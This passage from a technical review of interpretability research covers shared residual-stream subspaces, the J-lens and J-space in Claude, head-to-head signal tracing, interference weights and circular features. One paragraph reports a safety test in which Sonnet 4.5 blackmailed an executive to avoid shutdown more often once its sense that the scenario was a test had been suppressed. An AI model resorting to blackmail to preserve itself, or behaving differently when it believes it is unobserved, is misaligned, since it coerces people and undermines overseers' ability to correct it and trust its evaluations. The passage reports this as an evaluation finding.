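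Wang also ranked GPT-2 small's neurons by how strongly they connect to the five induction heads. Removing the top 100 had almost no effect. Removing the top 1,000 reduced the gain by 19.5 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for matched random neurons. The neurons seem to contribute to copying, with the contribution spread over hundreds of them.

### A hub in the projection-kernel graph

Yamagiwa and colleagues drew a sparser graph of GPT-2 small, using the 20 highest projection-kernel values for each kind of composition. Head 7 in layer 4 stands out as a hub. It reads its values from directions that many earlier heads write to, and many later heads read their keys from the directions it writes to.

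One way to find hubs systematically is to check which later head and which earlier head each head overlaps with most. In this comparison, head 7 in layer 4 ranked first both as a receiver through values and as a sender to keys. It is an identity head, which means it attends almost entirely to its own position. It therefore reads the stream at one token and adds a transformed version back at the same token.

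This fits the idea of a relay, but it doesn't explain why a relay would be needed, since anything earlier heads wrote at that position is still in the stream, where later heads could read it directly. Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet separate the head's contribution from what the stream carries anyway. Perhaps the head moves information from directions that few later heads read into directions that many read. The projection kernel can't test this, because it compares subspaces without tracking how the head changes a vector between reading and writing it. The hub scores also don't correct for a head's layer, even though a head in layer 1 can receive only from layer 0.

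### A plane that copying depends on

Instead of comparing heads with one another, Wang also asked which directions of the stream the whole set of heads uses most. Take a unit direction v and a matrix X whose columns are the directions that a head's query, key, value or output weights read from or write to. The share of X's squared weight that lies along v is ‖Xᵀv‖²/‖X‖². Adding up these shares over all the matrices gives

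vᵀSv, where S = Σ XXᵀ/‖X‖²

GPT-2 small has four matrices for each of its 144 heads, plus the token embedding, position embedding and unembedding, or 579 in all. For each matrix, the shares of any 768 perpendicular directions add up to 1, so the average direction receives a total of 579/768, or about 0.75. The directions that receive the most are the eigenvectors of S with the largest eigenvalues. This is the calculation behind principal component analysis (PCA), applied to weights rather than activations. Because reading and writing count equally, a direction that many heads read can rank high even if few write to it.

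The eigenvalues decrease smoothly, so no gap marks where a shared subspace ends. Wang keeps the ten leading directions and picks the pair with the highest ratio of overlap with position to overlap with the token embedding. This choice is based on the hypothesis that the directions relevant to copying should carry position, because induction heads find a token by its place relative to an earlier match.

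The chosen plane therefore depends partly on the selection as well as the map. On Pythia-160M, the two leading directions without this selection removed only 46 percent of the induction gain, against 95.8 percent for the selected pair. The plane in Pythia also depends on activations as well as weights. Pythia has no position embedding, so Wang estimated the position directions by averaging activations at each position over 32 sequences of random tokens.

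To delete the plane, Wang subtracted the stream's projection onto it before every layer and before the unembedding. The table gives the share of the induction gain that this removed, then the rise in loss on ordinary text, in nats. It also includes the planes that contain the most variance in the activations (activation PCA) and in the position vectors (positional PCA).

| Model | Wang's plane | Activation PCA | Positional PCA |
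|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3%, +1.6 | 87.4%, +7.0 | 31.3%, +0.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5%, +3.4 | 88.5%, +7.7 | 2.3%, +0.1 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8%, +1.3 | 86.6%, +3.4 | 2.0%, +0.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 95.8%, +8.1 | 42.0%, +3.8 | 32.1%, +4.2 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9%, +9.7 | 78.0%, +7.2 | 87.9%, +6.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5%, +8.6 | 84.5%, +8.2 | 68.1%, +9.3 |

Deleting random planes removed at most 3 percent of the gain in these models. Wang left out GPT-Neo because deleting random planes there removed 60 to 98 percent. Two of the 4,096 dimensions in Pythia-6.9B can therefore have a very large effect. But the plane is not unique, since deleting the directions found by activation PCA removed more of the gain in two of the GPT-2 models.

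The increases in text loss are the larger problem. Guessing uniformly among about 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, so a rise of 9.7 nats leaves Pythia-2.8B with essentially no ability to predict text. It loses copying as part of this general breakdown. The damage is smaller in GPT-2, where Wang's plane is considerably more selective than activation PCA.

Some of the extra loss must come from the loss of copying itself, since ordinary text also repeats. For GPT-2 small, the community ablation gives a rough idea of how much. It removed slightly more of the induction gain and raised text loss by only 0.5 nats, so most of the 1.6 nats from deleting the plane probably reflects damage to something else. (In GPT-2 large the comparison goes the other way, but that community contains 184 heads, and removing it cost 4.8 nats.)

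Subtracting the projection deletes the stream's entire component in the plane, including its average, whereas Wang's head ablations kept each head's average output. If that component has a large constant part, removing it could disrupt every layer even if no information about copying passes through the plane. Replacing the component with its average would help to distinguish this disruption from the effect of losing information about copying.

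So "critical" can only mean that these models can't copy when the plane is zeroed. In GPT-2 small and large, the plane also seems to matter more for copying than for ordinary prediction. The experiment doesn't show that the plane is used only for copying, or that it carries the signal identifying which token to copy.

### The J-space

Gurnee and colleagues looked in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, for something that functions like the shared workspace in global workspace theory. According to this theory of the brain, many specialised processes run in parallel, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a workspace that many of them can read from. The researchers took no position on whether the models have experiences.

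Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, estimates how an activation in one layer affects what the model will output, now or later. A Jacobian is a matrix that gives the change in each output coordinate per small change in each input coordinate. For each layer ℓ, they computed

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(j)/∂h_ℓ(i)

where h_ℓ(i) is the stream vector in that layer at position i, and h_final(j) is the last layer's vector at the same or a later position j. The average runs over positions and 1,000 prompts. Multiplying J_ℓ by the unembedding W_U gives one row for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the row for "spider" with an activation estimates how far that activation inclines the model to say "spider" at some point. Averaging over many contexts is meant to isolate what the model could put into words from what it happens to be about to say.

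The vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, and in the middle layers these J-lens vectors span most of the stream. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that are sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with non-negative weights. This set is not a subspace in the usual sense, because the sum of two members may need 50 vectors and fall outside it. An activation's J-space component is the member of the set closest to it. These components account for at most 10 percent of the activations' variance.

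The main intervention swaps the strengths of two J-lens vectors in an activation. Suppose the vectors for "spider" and "ant" are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation's component in their plane is (3.6, 0.8), which is 3 times the first vector plus 1 times the second. Exchanging the two strengths gives (2.8, 2.4) and leaves everything outside the plane unchanged. When Gurnee and colleagues made such a swap while Claude read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", its answer changed from 8 to 6. Over 50 two-step questions of this kind, the swap produced the intended answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

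To test whether the J-space matters more than the rest of a concept's representation, researchers built concept vectors from average activations, without the J-lens, and split each vector into its J-space component and the remainder. In one test, the model thought of an item, such as a sport, and named it. In the other, it answered two-step questions. The percentages are the share of swaps that succeeded.

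| Part swapped | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors themselves | 88 | 60 |
| J-space component of the concept vector | 59 | 61 |
| Remainder | 5 | 28 |
| Remainder, with J-lens coordinates held fixed | 0 | 6 |

A naming swap counted as a success if the new item entered the model's top five outputs, and a two-step swap counted only if the new answer ranked first. The J-space component carried 6 to 7 percent of the concept vectors' variance in the naming test and 10 to 15 percent in the two-step test. The last row suggests that most of the remainder's effect depends on later layers writing the concept back into the J-space.

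Some tasks didn't depend on the J-space. After a swap exchanged Spanish and French there, Claude said that a Spanish passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The swap covered only the tokens of the question, so the continuation may have drawn on the unaltered passage. However, a broader ablation supports the same conclusion. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position over a range of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to output. The strongest version reduced performance on two-step reasoning to near zero but hardly affected performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions or sentiment judgements.

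They also used the method on a safety test in which Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. When they ablated the J-lens vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the model called the scenario a test in 3 percent of runs, down from 71 percent. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs.

### Testing for broadcast

A workspace should make the same content available to many computations. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by applying the same swap, replacing the vector for "France" with the one for "China", to prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 such functions, covering countries, months, animals and numbers, the intended answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. Countries worked best and numbers worst. This is fairly good evidence that several computations can read one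 vector, though nearly half of the trials failed even at double strength.

They also looked for broadcasting in the model's components. They fed single directions to the next MLP layer and divided the size of its output by the size for random directions. For J-lens vectors, this ratio rose to about 10 in the middle layers, while for the write directions of MLP neurons it stayed near 1. They also picked the 1 percent of attention heads that best amplified J-lens vectors while keeping them distinguishable from one another. Removing these heads reduced how often the model reported an artificially injected concept from 54 to 9 percent, while removing random heads from the same layers didn't reduce it. Removing the selected heads changed the model's top next-token prediction at only 5 percent of positions, compared with 2 percent for the random heads.

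### Objections to the J-space

Several of these results follow partly from how the J-lens works. Its vectors are directions to which the model's future outputs are unusually sensitive. A direction that the next MLP amplifies will tend to affect those outputs more, so high amplification is partly built into the selection. The comparison directions, such as neuron outputs and random vectors, were not selected in a similar way. A fairer control would use directions that affect the final layer as strongly as the J-lens vectors do but don't correspond to particular words.

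The naming test has the same weakness, because Gurnee and colleagues scaled all the swapped parts to equal size, and a push along a J-lens vector is designed to change which word the model outputs. They acknowledge that some link with verbal report is expected by construction. The spider example is harder to explain this way, since the vector for "ant" was selected for its effect on "ant", not on "6". They also checked that such swaps take effect in earlier layers than swaps of the answers themselves, which makes it less likely that the "ant" vector simply contains the answer. The definition of the J-space also doesn't guarantee that some tasks need it and others don't.

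J-lens vectors are also directions for reading, but the swaps write along them. The swaps' success suggests that the reading and writing directions are close enough for this purpose, but it doesn't show that the model's own components write concepts along those exact vectors. The method is also limited to concepts that match single tokens, which may be why numbers did poorly. Gurnee and colleagues regard the J-space as an approximation of whatever workspace the model has.

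The comparison with the brain is looser still, because Gurnee and colleagues did not find separate specialised processors, and what they call broadcasting happens in a single pass through the layers rather than through recurrent loops. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces responses from invited outside experts, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped to develop the workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain that Anthropic's report was still changing during their exchanges with one of its researchers, partly in response to their queries, so their involvement is closer to peer review than to replication. Outsiders can't repeat the main experiments on Claude's weights, but they can apply the J-lens to open models,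 and *J-Space*, an article on the Hugging Face website, sets out to do so on a small example.

### Weights or activations

Wang's census uses no text, so it covers connections that a particular set of prompts might never activate. It also gives every matrix equal weight, whether or not the component is active when it matters. The J-lens measures effects in a running model, so it accounts for attention patterns, nonlinearities and normalisation. But its averages depend on the 1,000 prompts. It would also miss a direction whose effects on the output cancel across contexts, even if many components read it.

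Wang selects directions that carry position and as little token content as possible, while every J-lens vector corresponds to a token. There would therefore be little reason to expect Wang's plane to lie in the J-space even if the two studies had a model in common, which they don't. The residual stream may well have several widely shared parts, such as one for position and another for concepts the model can name.

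Both studies suggest that variance is a poor guide to which directions components share. The J-space component is a small part of the activations, and Wang's plane always contains at least one direction that lies mostly outside the span of the two highest-variance directions. But deleting a direction that many components use disturbs all of them at once, which makes it hard to tell what the direction does. The J-space swaps are more informative because they replace one concept with another, so experimenters can predict a specific new answer.

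## Following a signal between two heads through a few dimensions

A composition score shows that one head could influence another, but not which directions carry the influence or what information they carry. To find out, researchers have split heads into single directions, starting either from what the writing head adds to the residual stream or from what the reading head's attention responds to.

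### Splitting the writer

Merullo and colleagues began with connections in GPT-2 small that earlier interventions on the indirect-object task had already established. They wrote the writer's OV matrix as a sum of 64 rank-one parts, one for each singular value, and scored each part against the reader separately. In the earlier notation for the composition score, the part that writes along direction a_l has the score

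C_l² = Σ p_k cos²θ_kl

where the sum runs over the reader's input directions. The part's own singular value cancels out. The squared score of the whole head is the average of these C_l², weighted by the writer's shares q_l.

That average can hide a narrow channel. Suppose a writer amplifies 64 directions equally, and one of them scores 0.2 with the reader while the others score about 0.036, the chance level. The whole head then scores only 0.044.

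In GPT-2 small, each of the four S-inhibition heads has one part that dominates its connection to a name mover head (layer 9, head 9). For one of these S-inhibition heads (layer 8, head 6), this part scores five standard deviations above the average of the head's parts. The duplicate-token head (layer 3, head 0) connects to the S-inhibition heads mainly through two parts. On long sequences of random tokens, the write directions of these two parts separate repeated tokens from new ones quite well.

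To test whether the model uses these directions, Merullo and colleagues set individual singular values to zero. They then measured the name mover's attention to the right name minus its attention to the first mention of the wrong name. Removing the best-matched part of one S-inhibition head usually reduced this difference by 7 to 14 percent, though it had little effect for head 3 in layer 7. These reductions are modest, but the four heads do similar work, so the others can partly make up for the loss of one.

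In a more informative experiment, they kept one part of each S-inhibition head and removed the other 63. The attention difference fell from 0.7 to 0.3 when they kept the best-matched parts, and to 0.04 when they kept the parts with the largest singular values. The name mover therefore doesn't rely on the directions that these heads amplify most.

A high score for a single part still doesn't guarantee a strong effect. Among heads in earlier layers, head 3 in layer 8 has the part that best matches the name mover's queries, but removing that part changed the attention difference on the indirect-object task by less than 0.01. The head seems to attend to words that could plausibly come next. After "I am eating", for example, it attends far more to an earlier "pork" than after "I am drinking". But when Merullo and colleagues pushed the stream along this part's write direction, the name mover's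 attention to the word head 3 had attended to rose inconsistently, and only from 9 to 12 percent on average.

### A line with two ends

A rank-one part can only write along a line, so researchers can easily test what different points on the line do. Merullo and colleagues replaced an S-inhibition head's entire output with a multiple of the relevant write direction, using 100 prompts in which the right name came first and 100 in which the wrong name did.

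Pushing head 10 in layer 8 one way along its line made the name mover avoid whichever name came first, and pushing it the other way made the name mover avoid the second. The replacement vector contained no information from the prompt, so the direction must specify a position in the text rather than a particular name. Neither random heads nor parts of heads with other functions had this effect. Adding or removing the two-dimensional duplicate-token signal at one of the names also changed which name the name mover avoided.

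Attention is only an intermediate step, so they also patched the inhibition directions between pairs of nearly identical prompts and measured the output. On average, the patch removed 97.5 percent of the gap between the logits of the two names. In 35 percent of cases, it made the model prefer the other name. The patch therefore tended to leave the model undecided rather than reverse its answer. Other researchers had used gradient descent to find a single direction for the same purpose, which removed 111.5 percent of the gap and changed the preferred name in 45.1 percent of cases. It is impressive that directions taken from the weights come so close to one optimised for the task. (A patch can also succeed by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, so the result needs support from the weight edits.)

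### Recalling an item from a list

The S-inhibition heads are also active on ordinary web text, mainly in lists and elsewhere the model should avoid repetition. Merullo and colleagues therefore turned to a task with more than two candidates. In each prompt, one sentence lists some objects to buy, and another names all but one of them in a different order. The model has to supply the missing object. They wrote 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20.

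GPT-2 small does worse as the list grows, and it tends to choose the last item whether or not it is correct. Moving one S-inhibition head's output along its line could direct the name mover's attention to the first or last object, but not reliably to those in between. The researchers therefore varied three parts at once, one from head 9 in layer 7 and two from head 6 in layer 8. They tried 21 values for each and recorded which object received the most attention on average.

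The resulting three-dimensional space divides into regions, one for each position in the list. As the list gets longer, the regions for the middle items crowd together, and at around nine or ten objects the regions begin to break up. Merullo and colleagues suggest that this crowding helps explain why the model fails on long lists.

They then set the three parts to values from the region for the correct object. Accuracy rose from 64 to 86 percent on three-object lists and to about 51 percent on eight-object lists, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four objects. Choosing the region requires knowing where the answer is, so this isn't a practical way to improve the model. It does show that some mistakes come from the model failing to produce the right position signal, since supplying a better one corrects them. The remaining mistakes are consistent with a crowded channel, but they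 could also come from other heads that copy words or from the limited range of values the researchers tried.

Larger models from the Pythia and OPT families, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, also get worse with longer lists, though more slowly. Merullo and colleagues did not test whether these models use a similar three-dimensional space, so the explanation for these errors applies only to GPT-2 small.

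### No single direction for induction

Using this method, Merullo and colleagues found no comparable channel for K-composition. They split the previous-token head (layer 4, head 11) into parts and scored each part against the keys of an induction head (layer 5, head 5), but none stood out.

The heads are probably still connected. In Wang's map, the same previous-token head had the highest whole-head score with the keys of all five induction heads. We would expect a high overall score without an outlying part if the channel uses many directions. The number of dimensions a channel needs seems to depend on what it carries. This one probably needs many, since it has to specify which of about 50,000 tokens came before, whereas an S-inhibition head only needs to indicate one of a few positions.

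### Splitting an attention score

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, started from the reader instead. They wrote a head's QK matrix in terms of its singular values σ_k, query-side directions u_k and key-side directions v_k. The attention score between positions i and j then becomes a sum of 64 terms:

score = Σ σ_k (u_k · x(i)) (v_k · x(j))

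Appending a 1 to each stream vector makes the same formula work for GPT-2, which adds biases to queries and keys. A term is large only if both stream vectors have large components along the matching directions, or if σ_k is large enough to make up for smaller components. This makes the decomposition specific to an input, unlike a composition score. It also doesn't depend on the arbitrary choice of coordinates inside the head.

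To pick out the important terms, they discard the largest set whose sum is zero or less and keep the rest. Suppose a head had only seven terms, 12, 7, 1.5, 1, 0.5, −1 and −2. The last five add up to zero, so they discard those and keep 12 and 7, which add up to the full score of 19.

Franco and Crovella applied this rule to 256 indirect-object prompts, wherever a head gave more than half its attention to one token other than the first. The rule usually kept 20 or fewer of the 64 terms, and often only two or three. It kept similarly few on 256 unrelated passages. However, the rule lets negative terms cancel positive ones, so some of the discarded terms can be large. They found that strongly negative terms, which the rule discards, help determine when a head does not attend to a token.

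The number of terms varies with the head's function. The previous-token head that has no single dominant write direction mostly uses one term to determine where it attends, since it only has to identify the adjacent position. The duplicate-token head uses many terms because it has to check whether two tokens are identical. Head 6 in layer 8 consistently uses about six terms.

Singular directions could plausibly match the features a head responds to. Among rank-one matrices of a given size, the one that gives the highest score to a particular pair of stream vectors has those vectors as its singular directions, so training may push the QK matrix towards such pairs. But features may not be perpendicular to one another, as singular directions are. If a head responds to two features with a cosine of 0.6 between them, at least one must be spread over several singular terms.

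### Finding who wrote the important terms

Once the important terms are known, one can ask which earlier heads wrote them. Franco and Crovella take an earlier head's output o at the query position and calculate

contribution = Σ √σ_k (u_k · o)

over the terms they kept, with each u_k signed so that its dot product with x(i) is positive. The calculation for the key position uses v_k instead. Taking the square root divides each singular value equally between the query and the key.

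To check whether the selection helps, they traced which heads contribute to the queries of two name movers at the end of the sentence. The four S-inhibition heads should be among them. When they used all 64 directions, many heads had large contributions and the known ones did not stand out. With only the selected directions, head 6 in layer 8 stood out for both name movers, and two of the other S-inhibition heads became visible for one of the name movers.

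The researchers repeated the calculation from each head they found and kept only the links that occurred most often, which gave a graph of 21 heads. The graph included 11 of the 16 known heads that such a trace could reach, for a recall of 0.69 and a precision of 0.52. A trace that used the whole stream vectors missed most of the known heads. The ten extra heads may belong to the circuit, because the original study of it was incomplete, but their presence in the graph isn't enough to show that they matter.

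Franco and Crovella therefore intervened on individual links. They subtracted the traced signal either from the writer's output, which affects every later component, or from the reader's input alone. Nearly all the subtractions they tested reduced the model's preference for the right name, and adding the signal a second time increased it. Each intervention changed the stream vector very little, with the cosine similarity between the original and changed vectors usually above 0.999. But for some links to another name mover, removing the signal from the reader's input lowered the reader's attention score and improved the model's answer. A signal can therefore cause a head to attend to a token without that attention helping the model.

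### The same methods in other models

Merullo and colleagues found a similar inhibition channel in Pythia-160M, where one part of head 6 in layer 6 carries most of the signal to a head that resembles a name mover. Adding that part from the finished model to earlier training checkpoints strengthened inhibition, and subtracting it weakened inhibition. But they couldn't calculate Q- or K-composition scores in Pythia because it uses rotary position embeddings, which make the effective QK matrix depend on the distance between two tokens.

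*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by applying the rotations to the stream vectors, which leaves one fixed QK matrix per head. Its method, ACC++, improves on the one in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025). ACC++ estimates how much each combination of an earlier component and one of the reader's singular directions contributes to the attention weight. It then removes combinations from the calculation in order of importance until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed combinations become links in a graph.

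They traced signals in the indirect-object task and two others, and most used a single direction. The table gives the average number of links per prompt on the indirect-object task. It also gives the share of signals for which a language model could write a description that fitted the signal's strongest examples better than random ones.

| Model | Links, 2025 method | Links, ACC++ | Signals with a fitting description |
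|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

Low-dimensional signals that control attention therefore also occur outside GPT-2 small. They are harder to describe in Gemma, though, and a description only had to beat random examples to count as fitting. The smaller graphs aren't necessarily more complete. If several heads write the same signal, removing a few may push the attention weight below the threshold, and the method then stops before reaching the others. The method also doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write a signal.

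Tracing each prompt separately also reveals differences that averages hide. In GPT-2 small, the graphs fall into two groups, depending on whether the right name comes first or second. Head 9 in layer 9, a name mover, receives signals that point in partly opposite directions in the two groups. Franco and colleagues interpret this as two mechanisms, one that detects the second item in a pair and another that uses more general cues about sentence structure. Merullo and colleagues' results suggest a simpler explanation for part of the difference, because the inhibition signal they found points in opposite directions along one line for the two name orders. In Pythia-160M, the graphs instead group by the wording of the prompt.

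mGPT, a multilingual model, also shows a main division by name order. Within each group, the graphs divide by language, even though the languages share many of the same heads. Graphs for more closely related languages were more alike, but this comparison covers only six pairs of languages.

### Virtual weights between learned features

Features can also be the writers and readers, in place of heads. If researchers have trained sparse autoencoders at two points in a model, they can connect an earlier feature to a later one by computing the virtual weight between them. This weight is the dot product e · d, where d is the earlier feature's decoder vector and e is the later feature's encoder vector. Researchers do the same with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input.

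Superposition complicates reading this as a wiring diagram with a meaning at each end of every wire. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) explain why in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, a note they describe as very preliminary. Features that share dimensions must have nonzero dot products, whether or not a connection between them is useful to the model's computation.

The earlier toy model with five features in two dimensions shows the problem. It is supposed to copy each feature to its own output, so the ideal table of weights has five ones and 20 zeros. But the network stores the features as a pentagon. If their vectors have length 1, each feature has a weight of cos 72° = 0.31 with its two neighbours and cos 144° = −0.81 with the other two. All 20 entries that should be zero are therefore nonzero, and half of them are almost as large in magnitude as the five ones. Someone who knew all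 five features perfectly could still wrongly conclude from the weights that each feature strongly suppresses two others.

Features that never occur together make this worse. Olah and colleagues trained a toy model on two sets of 100 features, with only one set active at a time. The weights between the two sets varied more than those within each set, and some were very large and negative. A large negative weight from a feature in one set to a feature in the other doesn't increase the loss, because the second feature should be zero when the first is active, and the ReLU turns any negative input into zero. Training therefore does little to reduce the weight, even though it is useless.

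Attribution graphs avoid most of this problem by describing one prompt at a time. They connect only features that are active on that prompt, and each link's strength is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the virtual weight. Two features that never occur together can't be linked, however large their virtual weight is. Olah and colleagues say that avoiding interference was their group's main reason for studying such graphs. But each graph explains only one output and may not apply to another prompt.

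### Interference in a trained model

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) tests these ideas on a one-layer transformer trained on real text. The model has 2.9 million parameters and a 256-dimensional residual stream. About 331 million virtual weights connect its tokens, positions, transcoder features and output logits.

The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after the token "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" is to the output token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, the prediction gets worse. The weight seems to exist only because thousands of tokens have to share 256 dimensions.

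The study measures each weight's average effect on the output probabilities and, for some weights, the change in loss when it is removed. Helpful and harmful weights occur at every size, so a size cut-off doesn't separate them. Ranking weights by their effect on the output works better. It moves "utions" far down the list for "IN" and moves "E" up to second place. Deleting the 70 percent of weights with the least effect raises the loss by only 0.01 nats, and deleting 85 percent raises it by 0.1.

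Some large weights make sense, such as those from a feature for Chinese text to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Large weights can also mislead when inputs along another path nearly cancel their effect. For example, one feature is active on newlines, but its largest positive input weights come from positions in the text. Inputs through attention nearly cancel these position inputs, leaving a roughly constant offset. Someone who looked only at the position weights might wrongly conclude that the feature detects position.

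Even after removing the ineffective weights, the model has more helpful virtual weights than it has parameters. Filtering makes individual connections easier to trust, but it doesn't produce a short description of the model. This measurement also comes from a very small model. Earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku found that many virtual weights connect features that were never active together over millions of tokens, but it didn't measure whether those weights did harm.

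### Matching features across layers

In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) compare decoder vectors with each other, instead of multiplying them by encoder vectors, to measure whether two features have similar write directions. For each feature in the stream after a given layer of Gemma 2 2B, they separately find the most similar feature in the stream before that layer, in the attention output and in the MLP output. A close match only in the earlier stream suggests that the feature was already there, while a close match only in the MLP output suggests that the MLP has just written it.

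They tested the matches by subtracting the matched feature's contribution and checking whether the later feature switched off. Removing the most similar feature worked much better than removing one chosen at random from the five most similar. When a feature had matches in both the stream and the MLP or attention output, removing only one had less effect, which is consistent with both contributing. Judging by these matches, the model forms fewer new features after about layer 18 of 26. Few features had an active match in the attention output, and the same was true to some extent with sparse autoencoders for a Llama model.

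Laptev and colleagues also linked the matches across many layers and used them for steering. Reducing matched features in several layers suppressed scientific topics better than reducing only the initial features. Boosting matched features made a topic more prominent but often made the text less coherent.

These results support using the matches to follow a feature, but many matches are less informative than they look. Anything in the stream before a layer stays in the sum unless a component cancels it, so finding the same direction one layer later doesn't show that any component used it. The method can also miss the most interesting steps, in which an MLP reads one feature and writes a different one. If an MLP reads "Texas" and writes "Austin", the decoder vectors of the two features may have little in common. Finding that connection requires knowing what the MLP responds to, which decoder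 vectors alone don't show.

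## Features that occupy a plane or a curve rather than a line

A single direction works well for a property that varies in degree, but badly for the day of the week, because the days form a cycle. If they lay along a line from Monday to Sunday, those two days would be the furthest apart, even though Monday follows Sunday. A circle places every day next to both of its neighbours, but it takes up a plane. A plane isn't always a single feature, because it could also hold two unrelated features, one along each axis.

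### Tests for a feature that can't be split

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts a and b that meet one of two conditions. The first is separability, which means that the parts are statistically independent:

p(a, b) = p(a) p(b)

Here p is the probability distribution over inputs on which the feature is active. Their example is the latitude and longitude of places. The second condition is that the feature is a mixture:

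p(a, b) = w p₁(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) p₂(a, b)

Suppose a feature's coordinates are split into two parts, a and b. The feature is separable if a and b are statistically independent. It is a mixture if, with probability w, b is exactly zero and only a varies, while the rest of the time the values come from a second distribution that never overlaps the first. For example, dog breeds would be a mixture if each breed had its own direction and only one was active at a time. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it separable or a mixture.

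Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature f comes to each condition:

S = min I(a; b)
M = max P(|v · f + c| < ε √E[(v · f + c)²])

The separability index S is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations, where mutual information measures how much knowing one part reveals about the other. The mixture index M is the largest share of points that fit into a thin band, over all choices of the vector v and offset c. The tests use ε = 0.1, which controls the band's width. An irreducible feature should have a high S and a low M.

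Seven equally likely days, spaced evenly around a circle, do well on both. Even with the least informative axes, one coordinate provides 1.95 of the 2.81 bits needed to identify the day, and no straight line passes through more than two of the seven points. But four equally likely seasons would form a square, and if its corners are at (±1, ±1), the two coordinates are independent. The definition would therefore count the seasons as two binary features, even though they form a cycle. It describes how the points are distributed, so it can't show whether a model uses them as a unit.

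### Circles for days and months

Engels and colleagues searched for such features with sparse autoencoders. Training favors having few directions active at once, so an autoencoder tends to represent a circle with many directions pointing to different parts of it, rather than with two directions that would usually both be active. They therefore grouped similar directions and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time.

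In GPT-2 small, the groups for days, months and years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in calendar order. They ranked 9th, 28th and 15th for irreducibility among 1,000 groups. The ranking depends somewhat on how the two indices are combined, and another method put months 105th. The researchers couldn't interpret many of the other high-scoring groups, so it's unclear how common such features are.

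They then gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10, about as many as expected from random guessing, so a model can represent the days in a circle without being able to calculate with them.

On a circle, this calculation becomes adding angles. Suppose Monday is at 0 degrees and each later day is another 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees round, so Friday is at 205.7 degrees. Going two days past Friday adds 102.9 degrees, which gives 308.6, the angle for Sunday. Going three days past Friday adds 154.3 degrees, which gives 360, the same angle as Monday, so the week wraps round without a special rule.

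Friday has coordinates (−0.90, −0.43). Rotation by an angle t turns (x, y) into (x cos t − y sin t, x sin t + y cos t), which here gives (0.62, −0.78), the point for Sunday. For a fixed number of days, the rotation is a linear map. But when the number comes from the prompt, the model has to multiply the day's coordinates by the number's coordinates, which takes a nonlinear step.

To test whether the models use the circle, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the five directions in which activations at the day or month token varied most to a point on a unit circle. They then wrote the point for a different day or month into that plane and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day or month, so two coordinates were enough to carry nearly all the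 relevant information. The intervention usually worked better than swapping all five directions, but that swap left the rest of the activation unchanged, possibly with traces of the original day or month.

Writing a new day into the autoencoder's plane in layer 8 of Mistral also favoured the new answer, by an average of 2.01 logits, compared with 2.58 for the plane fitted to the task. When the researchers applied each plane two layers earlier, the autoencoder's plane still had an effect of 2.32 logits, while the fitted one had almost none. They also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the angle. These results show that later layers read the day named in the prompt from the angle, but they don't prove that Mistral finds the answer by rotation.

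Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every feature is a single direction, from a weak form, in which some features are. The circles are evidence against the strong form, but they are compatible with linear reading and writing because each lies in a small subspace that a matrix can read.

### Counting characters to the end of a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), a separate study from the J-space work, gives the most detailed account of how a model uses a curved feature. It examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model has to compare the number of characters on the current line with the width of earlier lines, then determine whether the next word fits. It receives only tokens, which aren't labelled with their lengths. In the main example, the limit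 is about 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word should be "aluminum". The word doesn't fit, so the model gives a newline a probability of 0.79.

After layer 1, a linear probe can predict the character count almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.985, even though the count doesn't lie along a line. The average activations for each count from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 percent of their variance. The probe works because it requires only one direction along which the count increases, and a curve can have such a direction.

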